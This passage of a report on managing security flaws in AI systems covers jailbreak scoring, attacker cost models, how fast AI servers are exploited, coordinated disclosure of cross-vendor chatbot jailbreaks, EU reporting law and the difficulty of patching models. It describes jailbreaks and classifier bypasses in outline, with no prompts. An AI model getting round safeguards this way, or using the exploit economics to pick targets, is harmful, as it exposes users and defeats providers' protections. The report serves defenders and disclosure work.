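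| BM, model blast radius | Share of individual models it works on, out of at most 31 |
| RT, retargetability | Share of the tested forbidden subjects it works for; 0 if it can't be adapted to other subjects |
| FD, fidelity | Average quality of the forbidden answers, from 0 to 1 |

A jailbreak that works for half the subjects (RT = 0.5) and produces fairly good answers (FD = 0.8) gets 3.9 points from these two terms wherever it works. If it works on one model from one vendor, the total is 10 × (0.05 + 0.0048 + 0.15 + 0.24), or about 4.4.

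| Where the jailbreak works | BV | BM | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model from one vendor | 0.2 | 0.03 | 4.4 |
| One model from each of five vendors | 1 | 0.16 | 6.6 |
| All 31 models from all five vendors | 1 | 1 | 7.9 |

Giving vendors more weight than models makes sense, because a jailbreak that works on models from several companies probably exploits something they have in common. But the score leaves out the number of users. If the single model in the first row has 500 million users and the five in the second row have 100,000 each, the first flaw affects a thousand times as many users but scores 2.2 points lower. Anyone using the score to decide what to repair first has to add the user numbers separately.

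The score also gives all forbidden subjects equal weight. 0DIN's standard tests include instructions for making a nerve agent and the text of a Harry Potter chapter, and a good answer to either raises the average fidelity by the same amount. 0DIN measures harm to society with a separate Social Impact Score.

Scores from different dates may not be comparable either. When 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* introduced the formula, the limit for models was 10. A jailbreak that works on seven models scores about 0.7 points less under the limit of 31 than under the limit of 10.

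### The attacker's calculation

Finding a flaw and developing an exploit costs an attacker about the same whether the exploit works on a hundred copies or a million. Let *D* be this development cost, *k* the cost of attacking each further copy, *v* the average gain from each copy and *R* the reach. The attacker's profit is:

**Profit = R × (v − k) − D**

If development costs $100,000, each attack costs $0.50 and the average gain is $2, the attacker breaks even at about 67,000 copies. With a reach of 5 million, like the phone app's on day 0 in the earlier example, the attacker could spend up to $7.5 million on development without losing money. With the server program's reach of 120,000, the limit is $180,000. A component that many products share is therefore worth more effort to attack, and its maker should expect more capable attackers than any one of those products would attract.

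An exploit that reaches few targets can still justify its development cost if each target is valuable enough. If each copy runs on a GPU server with cloud credentials worth $500 to the attacker, about 200 copies would cover a cost of $100,000. A spy who wants one company's secrets may pay the full development cost for a single target.

The development cost falls sharply once a supplier publishes a flaw, because the notice and the patch show attackers where to look. AI tools may reduce it further. If the cost falls from $100,000 to $1,000, the attacker in the first example needs only about 670 copies to break even, so software with few users also becomes worth attacking.

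The evidence so far doesn't show that attackers exploit a larger share of flaws when flaws become easier to find. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for flaws in general. But researchers who report flaws they found with such tools are usually trying to get them repaired, so these figures may be a poor guide to what attackers do with the same tools.

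### How quickly attackers use flaws in AI software

The security company Sysdig runs decoy servers and records when attackers first try a newly published flaw on them. It reported on these AI and data tools in 2026:

| Software | Use | GitHub stars | First recorded attempt after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy | Runs language models | 7,798 | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| Marimo | Interactive Python notebooks | About 20,000 | Under 10 hours |
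| Langflow | Builds AI agents | More than 145,000 | Within 20 hours |

The LMDeploy time comes from The Hacker News' *LMDeploy CVE-2026-33626 Flaw Exploited* (2026) and the Marimo time from Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE*. For Langflow, SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) also reports that an attacker had stolen sensitive data within 25 hours. The attempts on Zenity Labs' LiteLLM decoys fit the same pattern.

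A product's popularity does not seem to determine how quickly attackers reach it. Langflow, the most popular product compared here, has about 18 times as many GitHub stars as LMDeploy, the least popular, but attackers may have taken longer to make their first recorded attempt on Langflow. Sysdig concludes that attackers now exploit critical flaws in AI infrastructure within hours, however few installations there are.

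That conclusion is reasonable for the flaws Sysdig observed, but these few cases can't show that popularity makes no difference. Stars are bookmarks and measure installations only loosely. The flaws also differed in how easy they were to exploit, and the times depend on when an attacker found one of Sysdig's decoys. More importantly, all three flaws are in the table because someone attacked them, so popularity could still affect whether attackers use a flaw at all, even if it has little effect on how soon they start.

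OWASP found that the number of security advisories for agent software also seems to depend partly on how widely people have adopted it, according to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*. This may be because researchers have more reason to examine popular software for flaws.

Sysdig suspects that attackers use AI to turn advisories into exploits, but it infers this mainly from the attackers' speed. Either way, a small user base is a poor reason to wait until next week to fix a critical flaw in an internet-facing server. The server's operator also shouldn't wait for an official list to confirm the danger. Sysdig noted that the LMDeploy flaw wasn't on CISA's list even though attackers had already used it.

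### Reach in the EU AI Act

European law also uses reach to decide which AI models need closer attention. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation used (European Commission, 2025). Under *Article 51* of the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

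The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*, as it stood in June 2026, lists the criteria for such a decision. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. A model is presumed to have this impact once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Another criterion is the number of registered end-users, with no threshold.

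A model with more than 10,000 business users meets one criterion for systemic risk, but the European Commission must still assess the model overall, including what it can do, before classifying it that way. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Classification under the law therefore depends on both how many people a model reaches and how much harm it could do, and a supplier should consider both when deciding what to repair.

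The threshold of 10,000 business users is a rough measure of a model's reach. A model with 10,000 small firms as customers meets it, but one with 9,000 business customers and 50 million private users doesn't, though the Commission can consider the private users separately. The threshold also works better for hosted models than for open-weight ones, since people can run downloaded weights without registering with the developer. Because it counts users of the whole model, it doesn't measure how far a particular flaw in that model spreads.

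### Ranking three flaws

Suppose a team has to repair three flaws, one at a time. The first lets attackers trick users of a hosted chatbot into small fraudulent payments. The second exposes access keys on servers that run language models, and the third lets attackers shut down a hospital's AI scheduling system. If each vulnerable copy or user has a 0.01% chance of falling victim to an attack on any given day, the expected daily harm from a flaw is its reach (the number of vulnerable copies or users) times 0.0001 times the loss per attack.

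| Flaw | Loss per attack | Reach | Expected harm per day | Days to repair | Daily harm ÷ days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | $10 | 5 million users | $5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Model server | $5,000 | 100,000 servers | $50,000 | 30 | 1,667 |
| Hospital scheduling | $220,000 | 500 hospitals | $11,000 | 5 | 2,200 |

The last column shows how much daily harm each repair removes per day of work. If harm continues at a steady rate until each repair is finished, the team minimizes total harm by working from the highest figure to the lowest.

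| Rank by | Order of repair | Total loss until all three are repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Hospital, server, chatbot | $1.985 million |
| Reach | Chatbot, server, hospital | $1.951 million |
| Daily harm | Server, hospital, chatbot | $2.065 million |
| Daily harm ÷ days to repair | Chatbot, hospital, server | $1.871 million |

Starting with the flaw that does the most harm per day gives the worst result here, because the other two go unrepaired for a month while the team works on it. The differences are modest, though, and better information can easily change the order. If an exploitation list shows that attackers have started using the server flaw and its daily chance of attack rises tenfold, its figure in the last column becomes 16,667 and it should be repaired first. If different teams can repair the flaws at the same time, they don't need to choose an order.

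The hospital figure assumes that a substitute product is available. An attacked hospital loses $100,000 on the first day and 20% more on each following day, as cancelled appointments pile up. After two days it switches to the substitute, having lost a total of $220,000.

If every scheduling product contains the same faulty component, the hospital has nothing safe to switch to. Its losses still grow by 20% a day, and if restoring its own system takes ten days, they total about $2.6 million, almost 12 times the loss from an outage one-fifth as long. The expected daily harm across all 500 hospitals rises from $11,000 to about $130,000, and the figure in the last column rises from 2,200 to about 26,000.

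The hospital flaw now comes first, followed by the chatbot and the server. Its reach, its repair time and the damage on the first day of an attack have not changed. Keeping the old order would delay the hospital repair by only one day and save chatbot users five extra days of waiting, but the total loss would still be about $105,000 higher.

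## Notifying every affected supplier

A team can repair only the products it controls. If other companies' products contain the same faulty component, someone has to tell those companies, preferably before attackers find out. In coordinated disclosure, this happens under an embargo, which means everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret until an agreed date.

An embargo is hard to keep when many suppliers share a flaw. Each supplier that learns of the flaw can prepare a patch for its own users, but may also leak the details. The first supplier to release a patch can also give attackers the information they need to attack the other suppliers' products.

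### Whom to tell first

When many products contain the same component, the component's maker is usually notified first, because most downstream suppliers can do little until the maker has written a patch. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises makers to set up contacts with their downstream suppliers in advance, since doing so during a case is slow and leads to mistakes. A supplier that receives a report about someone else's library can send the reporter to the library's maker or contact the maker directly.

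Downstream suppliers can sometimes protect their users without waiting for the upstream maker, as the makers of the three libraries that used Hydra did. It then makes sense to notify the upstream maker and the downstream suppliers at the same time. If developers have copied the faulty code, as with ShadowMQ, the reporter has to contact every project separately, and some may finish fixing it a year after others.

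The maker of a popular open-source library can't know everyone who uses it. Publishing a flaw is partly a way to reach the remaining suppliers, who learn that their products are affected when the public does. CERT/CC therefore treats having many users who depend on unknown suppliers as a reason for a shorter embargo.

Finding the right person can be even harder when a flaw affects a whole class of models. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) discusses a CERT/CC notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps. An attacker can alter an input so that such a classifier misclassifies it. The researchers who described the training method can't repair other people's products, and nobody has a list of the developers who used it, so a public notice is the only practical way to reach most of them.

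### What a coordinator does

Someone who finds a flaw in a library may not have the time or contacts to deal with fifty suppliers. A coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has done this work since 1988, can find the right people, pass on the report and track who has a fix ready. CERT/CC's *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure* also suggests involving a coordinator when a reporter and a supplier are in dispute, or when a flaw could seriously affect infrastructure. If a supplier has threatened to sue people who reported flaws, the coordinator can pass on the report without naming the reporter.

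If everyone in a case talks to everyone else, the number of conversations grows much faster than the number of participants. *N* participants form *N*(*N* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 8 participants have 28 possible conversations and 50 have 1,225. CERT/CC has traditionally avoided this by talking to each party separately. With 50 participants, including the coordinator, that takes only 49 conversations, but everyone may have to wait for the coordinator. In some of its largest cases, CERT/CC has instead used group calls and private mailing lists, which are faster but can make it harder to agree on what to do.

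### Setting the publication date

Many researchers, including Google's Project Zero, give suppliers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, doesn't recommend a fixed period in its disclosure guidelines, according to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*.

A case with many suppliers usually takes longer to resolve, which is a reason to choose a later date. But the chance of a leak also rises with the number of suppliers and the length of the embargo, so CERT/CC advises people to consider a shorter embargo for large cases. Suppose each supplier has the same chance, *q*, of leaking the flaw in any month, whatever the others do. For *n* suppliers and *m* months:

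**Chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − q)^(n × m)**

The table uses an invented value of 1% for *q*.

| Suppliers told | One month | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 45% | 70% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% | 95% |

Telling 50 suppliers and publishing after one month is slightly safer here than telling 20 and publishing after three. Real suppliers differ in how well they keep secrets, so these figures can't predict any particular case, but they show why a coordinator who wants to include more suppliers should also consider publishing earlier.

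Whether to notify a supplier depends largely on how many users it can protect. Suppose a leak during a one-month embargo would expose a million people whose suppliers would otherwise have repaired their products in time, and telling one more supplier raises the chance of a leak by at most one percentage point. The added risk is equivalent to exposing at most 10,000 people. If the supplier has 200,000 users and can repair its product within the month, telling it is worth the risk. If it has only 2,000 users, the risk to everyone else could outweigh the benefit.

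Notifying suppliers in order of how many customers they have would always favour large companies, whose customers may not have the most to lose. A small supplier might serve 2,000 hospitals, for example. CERT/CC aims to give all affected suppliers as much information as possible, as early as possible, and acknowledges that telling some before others raises questions of fairness.

The agreed date can change, as it did for LeftoverLocals. If a second person independently reports the same flaw, attackers may be able to find it too, so suppliers should consider working faster. If the details become public or someone finds evidence of attacks, CERT/CC regards the embargo as over. Everyone should then publish whatever advice they have, even if no patch is ready. A supplier can at least confirm that it is working on the problem, so that customers can decide whether to restrict or switch off the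 product in the meantime.

### When one supplier is ready and another is silent

A supplier that has finished its repair has good reason to release it, since every day of waiting leaves its customers open to attack. Customers of a slower supplier have equally good reason to want the first supplier to wait. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* gives both arguments and says there is no single right answer.

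When an open-source project releases an early patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. An attacker can then look for the same flaw in products that haven't been repaired. Sysdig's decoys recorded attacks on newly published flaws within hours. Leaving the repair out of the release notes doesn't hide the change in the code, and it makes customers less likely to install the update promptly.

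A hosted model's provider can usually fix its service without revealing as much. Outsiders may notice that a particular prompt no longer works, but they can't see the new filter or weights. The provider therefore has less reason to wait for other suppliers, as long as it doesn't announce the details.

CERT/CC gives this advice for some common difficulties:

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| A supplier is cooperating and has a good reason for needing more time | Consider a later publication date |
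| A supplier has had ample time and isn't making a serious effort | Publish, or ask a coordinator to step in |
| A supplier refuses to repair the flaw | The reporter is free to publish, or can ask a coordinator to step in |
| Nobody can find a contact at the supplier | Publish, or ask a coordinator to keep trying |
| One supplier insists on publishing before the others | Shorten the embargo, or tell that supplier later so that it is ready at the same time as the rest |

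Coordinators could also wait until publication to tell the fast supplier, but CERT/CC considers this nearly always the worst choice, because that supplier's customers then start with no protection. Coordinators do sometimes withhold a report from a supplier they can't trust to cooperate, but they would rather persuade it to wait. CERT/CC reminds impatient suppliers that they will probably face another shared flaw. A company that repeatedly publishes early may not receive the next report in time to prepare.

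If a supplier stops replying, CERT/CC says the reporter can publish once two conditions are met. The reporter must have tried repeatedly to get in touch and had no answer for at least two weeks. The agreed publication date must also have passed or, if there was no date, at least six weeks must have gone by since the supplier's last reply. The reporter should send the supplier a copy a few days before publishing. This gives the supplier a last chance to prepare without letting it delay everyone else's repairs indefinitely.

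### Two jailbreaks and seven suppliers

In spring 2025 CERT/CC coordinated a case in which no one could identify a shared component. David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle had each reported a jailbreak that worked on several companies' chatbots with nearly identical text. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025, VU#667211) lists eight services for the first jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The second worked on all of these except Meta AI.

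CERT/CC published the notice on April 25, 2025, after telling seven suppliers.

| Supplier | Date notified | Time before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 days |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 days |
| X, for Grok | April 8 | 17 days |

None of the suppliers had close to 90 days before publication. The short time matters less for hosted services, which their providers can change directly, but X had only a third as long as the first five suppliers. The notice doesn't show whether anyone told Microsoft before publication. It has no entry for the company, although Microsoft's Copilot is on both lists of affected services.

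CERT/CC wrote that various affected suppliers had provided statements and altered their services to stop the jailbreaks. Yet when it revised the notice on April 29, it listed a statement only from DeepSeek and recorded that it had received none from the other six suppliers. Some companies may have replied privately or changed their services without commenting, but a reader can't tell which services were safe by then. The unrepaired share, *u*, in the formula for reach was therefore unknown for each service, even though the list of affected services was public.

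CERT/CC lists DeepSeek's service as affected by both jailbreaks, but DeepSeek's entry gives its status as "Not Affected" for one and "Unknown" for the other. In its March 27 statement, DeepSeek accepted that the report described a jailbreak, but argued that the model had made up the internal settings it appeared to leak and that the problem was not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. "Not Affected" therefore seems to reflect a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability. Someone who checked only the status would wrongly conclude that the exploit had failed on DeepSeek.

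CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own. They let a user obtain forbidden material, such as phishing emails, malicious code, or instructions about weapons or drugs, but the notice doesn't describe any way to take over a server or read another customer's data. The risk was greater because the same text worked on so many services. If one company closed an attacker's account, the attacker could try another company's chatbot, and a fix by one supplier didn't protect the others. CERT/CC added that attackers could hide their activity behind legitimate services.

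CERT/CC took the near-identical results as a sign of a systemic weakness in many popular AI systems. That inference is reasonable, but the notice doesn't identify the cause. The companies could have used similar training methods, copied each other's safeguards, or made the same mistake independently. Whatever the cause, each supplier had to change its own service.

### Whether a model flaw should have a CVE number

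CERT/CC gave the two jailbreaks its own numbers, and its notice lists no CVE number for either. A CVE number gives suppliers, customers and scanners a common way to identify a flaw. People who work on AI security disagree about whether flaws in models should have CVE numbers.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that AI models usually shouldn't be assigned CVEs. NVIDIA interprets CVE policy as defining a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that responds to a jailbreak is still turning inputs into outputs as its training determined, so NVIDIA blames the application for failing to detect or limit the request. It compares the model to a database that runs a malicious query because a website passed it on unchecked, in which case both the fix and the CVE belong to the website.

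NVIDIA also argues that a number should help people repair something specific. Any model can be attacked in certain ways if strangers have unrestricted access to it, so giving each model a separate number for those attacks would add no information. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for backdoors deliberately trained into a model, because these belong to a particular set of weights that people can identify and track.

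The comparison with a database works well for the Transformers flaw, where the library trusted a file it shouldn't have, but it is less convincing for jailbreaks. Databases are supposed to carry out any valid query, while developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, so a successful jailbreak defeats a protection that is partly in the weights. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied showed that models also differ in how well they resist. A jailbreak can therefore be a problem for some models and not others, and a shared number helps people exchange that information.

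Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, agree that the existing system doesn't suit models, but want a parallel system that covers more. They point out that the CVE definition misses harms such as bias, because a model can treat a group of people unfairly without exposing data, corrupting it or making a service unavailable. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope.

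That definition needs some way to separate flaws from ordinary mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands may not matter much. A report that describes an easy, repeatable way to get past the filter is worth acting on. But a developer would consider some mistakes unacceptable even once, so a fixed error rate can't settle every case.

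Their proposal has four main parts:

1. The developer publishes what the model is for and what it should and shouldn't do.
2. The scope expands to include common uses that the developer didn't foresee.
3. An automated process checks whether a reported flaw can be reproduced.
4. An independent panel decides disputed cases.

Without the second part, a developer could avoid reports by describing the model's purpose very narrowly. The panel matters because a reporter may mistake normal errors for a flaw, and a supplier may reject a valid report by claiming that the model is within its expected error rate. Outsiders often can't check that claim.

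CVE numbers were assigned inconsistently to machine-learning flaws when Cattell and colleagues wrote. They found that MITRE recognised two CVEs for machine-learning systems. One, CVE-2019-20634, concerned an email filter from the security company Proofpoint that revealed enough information for an attacker to build a copy of its model and practise on it. The mitigation was to reveal less, which supports NVIDIA's view that the application is often the right place for a repair. But when researchers found a way past a malware detector from Cylance, another security company, the flaw received a CERT/CC notice and no CVE number.

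*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that flaw reports should reach every affected developer. A shared identifying number for each flaw could help with this even when it doesn't lead to a patch. Derivative models often inherit their parent model's jailbreaks, and the parent's developer may not know who makes the derivatives. If a flaw in the parent had a number, those makers could search for it. A number would be most clearly useful for a backdoored file of open weights, because a company can find the file in its inventory and delete it.

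Customers of hosted models would benefit less, because they usually can't see which version they are using. Cattell and colleagues also note that once a provider has repaired its service, nobody outside can reproduce the problem. A useful record for a hosted model would therefore need the date and result of each test of the exploit. Numbering every prompt that works on one model would soon make the important cases hard to find, so some threshold is necessary. A sensible one would be success on several suppliers' models, and the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's notice would easily meet it.

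### What European law now requires

Most of the disclosure described so far is voluntary. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes part of it compulsory for companies that sell hardware or software in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are already using, as well as severe security incidents. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives these deadlines for an exploited flaw:

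- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about it
- a final report no later than 14 days after a patch or mitigation is available

The company files each report through a single website that ENISA runs. The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security team, which normally passes it on to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. In exceptional cases, the national team can delay passing it on for security reasons. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that it continues after a company stops supporting a product.

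These rules don't replace coordinated disclosure. They apply only once someone has exploited the flaw, when CERT/CC would end an embargo anyway, and the reports go to authorities rather than other suppliers. ENISA plans to accept voluntary reports of unexploited flaws, but the website doesn't yet offer this.

The act covers products that run at least partly on the customer's side, so it treats AI products differently depending on how they reach customers.

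| AI product | Must its maker report exploited flaws now? |
|---|---|
| A company's chatbot app for phones, using a model on its own servers | Yes, and this probably includes the server software that the app needs |
| A phone app that uses another company's hosted model | Yes for the app, but the other company's service is generally not part of the product |
| A chatbot that people use only in a web browser | No, unless it supports the functions of a product that the act covers |
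| A graphics card, or inference software that a company sells for installation | Yes |
| A free open-source inference program that its makers don't earn money from | No, but an organisation that supports its development may have to from December 11, 2027 |

The act can therefore cover a hosted model when people use it through its maker's phone app but not when they open it in a browser. Large and medium-sized cloud providers have security duties under another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive. How the act applies to jailbreaks is less clear. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, reports that the European Commission may issue guidance on how the act fits with the AI Act.

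NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, tells manufacturers to report an exploited flaw in someone else's component once they confirm that it affects their own product. The Commission's guidance, adopted in July 2026, is narrower. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, a manufacturer must report the flaw only if attackers can use it in the manufacturer's own product and have done so. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it is the best evidence of how the Commission interprets the act.

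Suppose attackers exploit a flaw in LiteLLM on one company's server. Under the guidance, another company that sells a product containing LiteLLM doesn't have to report the flaw unless attackers have also exploited it in that product. Thousands of its customers could still be open to the same attack, so the number of companies that file reports is a poor measure of how far the exploit could spread.

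The act will also require manufacturers to tell a component's maker when they find a flaw in it, whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw. Orrick places this duty in Article 13, which applies from December 11, 2027, later than the reporting rules in Article 14. Manufacturers should use the maker's own disclosure process if it has one, to reduce the risk of the flaw becoming public before it's fixed. They don't have to report a flaw if they can confirm that the maker already knows about it.

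Manufacturers also have no duty to report upstream if the component has no maintainer, or if they no longer rely on the original maintainer for new versions and security fixes. The second exception probably covers many companies that copy a file from an open-source project and maintain it themselves. If one of them finds a flaw like ShadowMQ in its copy, it may have no legal duty to warn the original project or others that copied the file.

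## Repairing the component and getting the repair to users

A warning protects users only once someone acts on it. Who has to act and how quickly a repair can reach users depends on the component.

| Component | Who acts | How fast a repair can reach users | What may break | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider | Hours or days for a filter, longer for new weights | Harmless requests, and products tuned to the old behaviour | Users of other providers' models with the same flaw |
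| Open weights | The developer publishes new weights, then everyone who runs the model replaces their copy | The same day, for those who are watching | Answers change, and adaptations need redoing | Old copies, and derivatives whose makers do nothing |
| Library | The maintainers, then product makers, then operators | Hours with automatic updates, otherwise months or years | Programs that relied on the old version | Products that nobody maintains |
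| Copied code | Every project that copied it | At each project's own pace | Each project separately | Private copies and projects that nobody has found |
| Driver or firmware | The chip maker, then the device maker | Weeks or months | Speed, or compatibility with other software | Devices that no longer receive updates |
| Silicon | The chip maker | Only when the owner buys new hardware | Workarounds can cost speed or memory | Owners of every chip already sold |

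The times show what is possible rather than what usually happens. In most rows, several people have to act in turn, and the repair stops if any one of them does nothing.

### Why a model is harder to patch than a program

A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code without touching the rest of the program. In a model, each weight contributes to many answers, so training the model to refuse one kind of request can change how it responds to others. The developer can find out only by testing.

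The patch may also be incomplete. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to make image classifiers resist pictures with small, deliberate changes that mislead them. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. Few maintainers would release a library patch that did so much damage and failed so often. Defending against one attack can even make another easier. For instance, a classifier that gets better at spotting hidden tanks may become easier to trick into reporting tanks that aren't there.

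Cost can also prevent a repair. Lohn and Hoffman report that OpenAI left a bug in GPT-3, its best-known model at the time, because it didn't think the bug was serious enough to justify retraining at an estimated $4.6 million. These examples date from 2022 or earlier, and developers can now usually train a finished model a little further instead of starting again. That is much cheaper, but it doesn't guarantee a complete repair. When Tan and colleagues gave derivative models extra safety training, more than half of their jailbreak prompts still worked in each model family, although the training hadn't targeted those prompts.

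### Filters and other quick mitigations

Retraining a model takes time and may change its behavior, so developers often respond to a flaw first by adding a filter. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from Anthropic, and got it to identify flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that within 18 days the company had trained an improved classifier, a smaller model that checks for dangerous requests and answers. When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

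Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. This figure is Anthropic's own and covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations. Even a 1% success rate could be enough for an attacker who keeps trying, though Anthropic adds that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help.

The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than the old one did, particularly in routine coding and debugging. Some of this is unavoidable when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

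Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter reaches only this safety margin and not the dangerous material beyond it. The company made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and says that the Amazon technique never got beyond it. A wide margin is a reasonable choice for a model with unusual hacking ability, but much of the burden falls on programmers who do legitimate security work.

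An operator can also mitigate the flaw without judging requests, by disconnecting a tool, closing a server to strangers or replacing free text with a menu of questions. Each change takes minutes and works even if nobody yet understands the flaw, but the product does less until the operator restores the feature. Operators need to record why they made the change, or a colleague may reverse it before the patch arrives.

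### Why derivatives miss the parent's repair

A provider's filter protects only the people who use that provider's service. People who run open weights have to install and maintain their own filter, and replace their copy of the weights when the developer publishes a repaired version.

A derivative model needs more work, because its maker changed the old weights and the repaired version doesn't include those changes. Lohn and Hoffman point out that a software supplier normally sends every customer the same patch and a digital fingerprint to confirm they have the right file. When every derivative has different weights, no single patch or fingerprint works for all of them.

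The maker's safest course is to repeat the adaptation on the repaired parent. For a small model, this needn't take much computing power, as Tan and colleagues' adaptations showed. But the maker must still have the training data, and must test the result as if it were a new model. A quantised copy is easier to repair, since its maker only has to convert the repaired weights the same way as before.

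A possible shortcut is to work out how the repair changed each of the parent's weights and make the same change to the derivative:

**Repaired derivative = derivative + (repaired parent − original parent)**

If the repair raised one weight in the parent from 0.30 to 0.34, and the same weight in the derivative is 0.27, the derivative's new value is 0.31. This needs no training, but it works only if the repaired parent has the same structure as the original. The adaptation may also have changed the weights the repair depends on, in which case the updated derivative might still be vulnerable to the exploit or lose some of its specialized ability. For a LoRA derivative, the formula amounts to moving the small trained addition from the old parent to the repaired one.

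The evidence for rebuilding is somewhat better. Tan and colleagues found that derivatives still refused nearly all harmful requests that came without a jailbreak, so their parents' original safety training had survived light adaptation. A later repair might survive too. The results for the team's PGP-Guard defence don't settle this, because PGP-Guard leaves every jailbreak working on the parent and so isn't a true repair.

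Even if rebuilding works perfectly, each maker has to do it. In the earlier example, a base model has 100 derivatives, each with five quantised versions. If half of the makers at each step rebuild their model when the one above it changes, 50 derivatives get the repair, and so do 125 of their 250 quantised versions. In total, the repair reaches 175 of the 600 downstream models, or 29%.

### The cost of delay

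One copy that stays open to attack for one day adds one copy-day of exposure. Suppose an exploit works on a million copies, and once a patch is available the unrepaired share halves every 30 days. Half a million copies are still open after 30 days and 125,000 after 90. Adding up the exposure over the whole curve gives:

**Total exposure = copies × (delay + halving time ÷ ln 2)**

With no delay, the total is 1 million × 30 ÷ 0.693, or about 43 million copy-days, where 0.693 is the approximate natural logarithm of 2. If product makers take 60 days to pass on the fix, all 1 million copies stay vulnerable for those 60 days and the total rises to about 103 million.

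| Delay before users can install the fix | Time for the unrepaired share to halve | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 43 million copy-days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 73 million |
| 60 days | 15 days | 82 million |
| 60 days | 30 days | 103 million |

With the last row as the baseline, getting users to install the fix twice as fast saves about 22 million copy-days, while halving the makers' delay saves 30 million. The makers' delay is also especially dangerous if the upstream patch is already public.

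The formula assumes that everyone installs the fix eventually. If a tenth of the copies never get it, those 100,000 copies accumulate 36.5 million copy-days in the first year, nearly as much as the roughly 39 million from the other 900,000. After that, almost all the exposure comes from the copies that nobody updates.

### How quickly people install repairs

Measured adoption rates for AI software are scarce. PyPI compared downloads of two malicious LiteLLM versions with the library's usual traffic, and its *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. The rest were pinned, meaning someone had specified which version to use, so a new release wouldn't reach them until someone changed the setting.

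That suggests a curve with a fast start and a long tail. Suppose half of the million copies update at once and the number of unrepaired copies among the rest halves every 90 days. Total exposure is then 500,000 × 90 ÷ 0.693, or about 65 million copy-days, which is about 50% more than in the smooth example. The real tail may be longer, because PyPI's figure covers installations during a few hours. It includes automated builds that constantly reinstall LiteLLM, but not a server that someone set up months earlier and left alone.

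The Transformers downloads fit this pattern, since faulty versions still made up about 23% of the weekly total nearly three months after the repair. In the smooth example, about 14% of copies would still be unrepaired at that point, though a share of downloads isn't the same as a share of copies.

Ordinary software has a longer record of such repairs. Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java library Log4j, drew worldwide attention when it became public in late 2021. Sonatype's *Three Layers of Vulnerability Failure* reports that 13% of Log4j downloads in 2025 were still of vulnerable versions. If the unrepaired share had halved every 30 days, only about one copy in a million would have remained after 600 days. Sonatype sells tools for managing such components, but its commercial interest would not easily account for the figure.

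Sonatype blames the continued use of old versions on habit more than ignorance. Developers copy a pinned version from one project to the next, and nobody feels responsible for a library they use only because another one depends on it. Moving to a repaired version can also require companies to change their own programs, which is partly why they still use version 2.6 of commons-lang, another Java library. AI coding tools may prolong the problem by suggesting versions that were common in their training data.

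Other components have no patch to install. HeroDevs, which sells support for abandoned software, estimates that 5% to 15% of the components in large companies' software no longer receive updates. It is therefore not extreme to assume, as the calculation above does, that a tenth of copies never get the fix.

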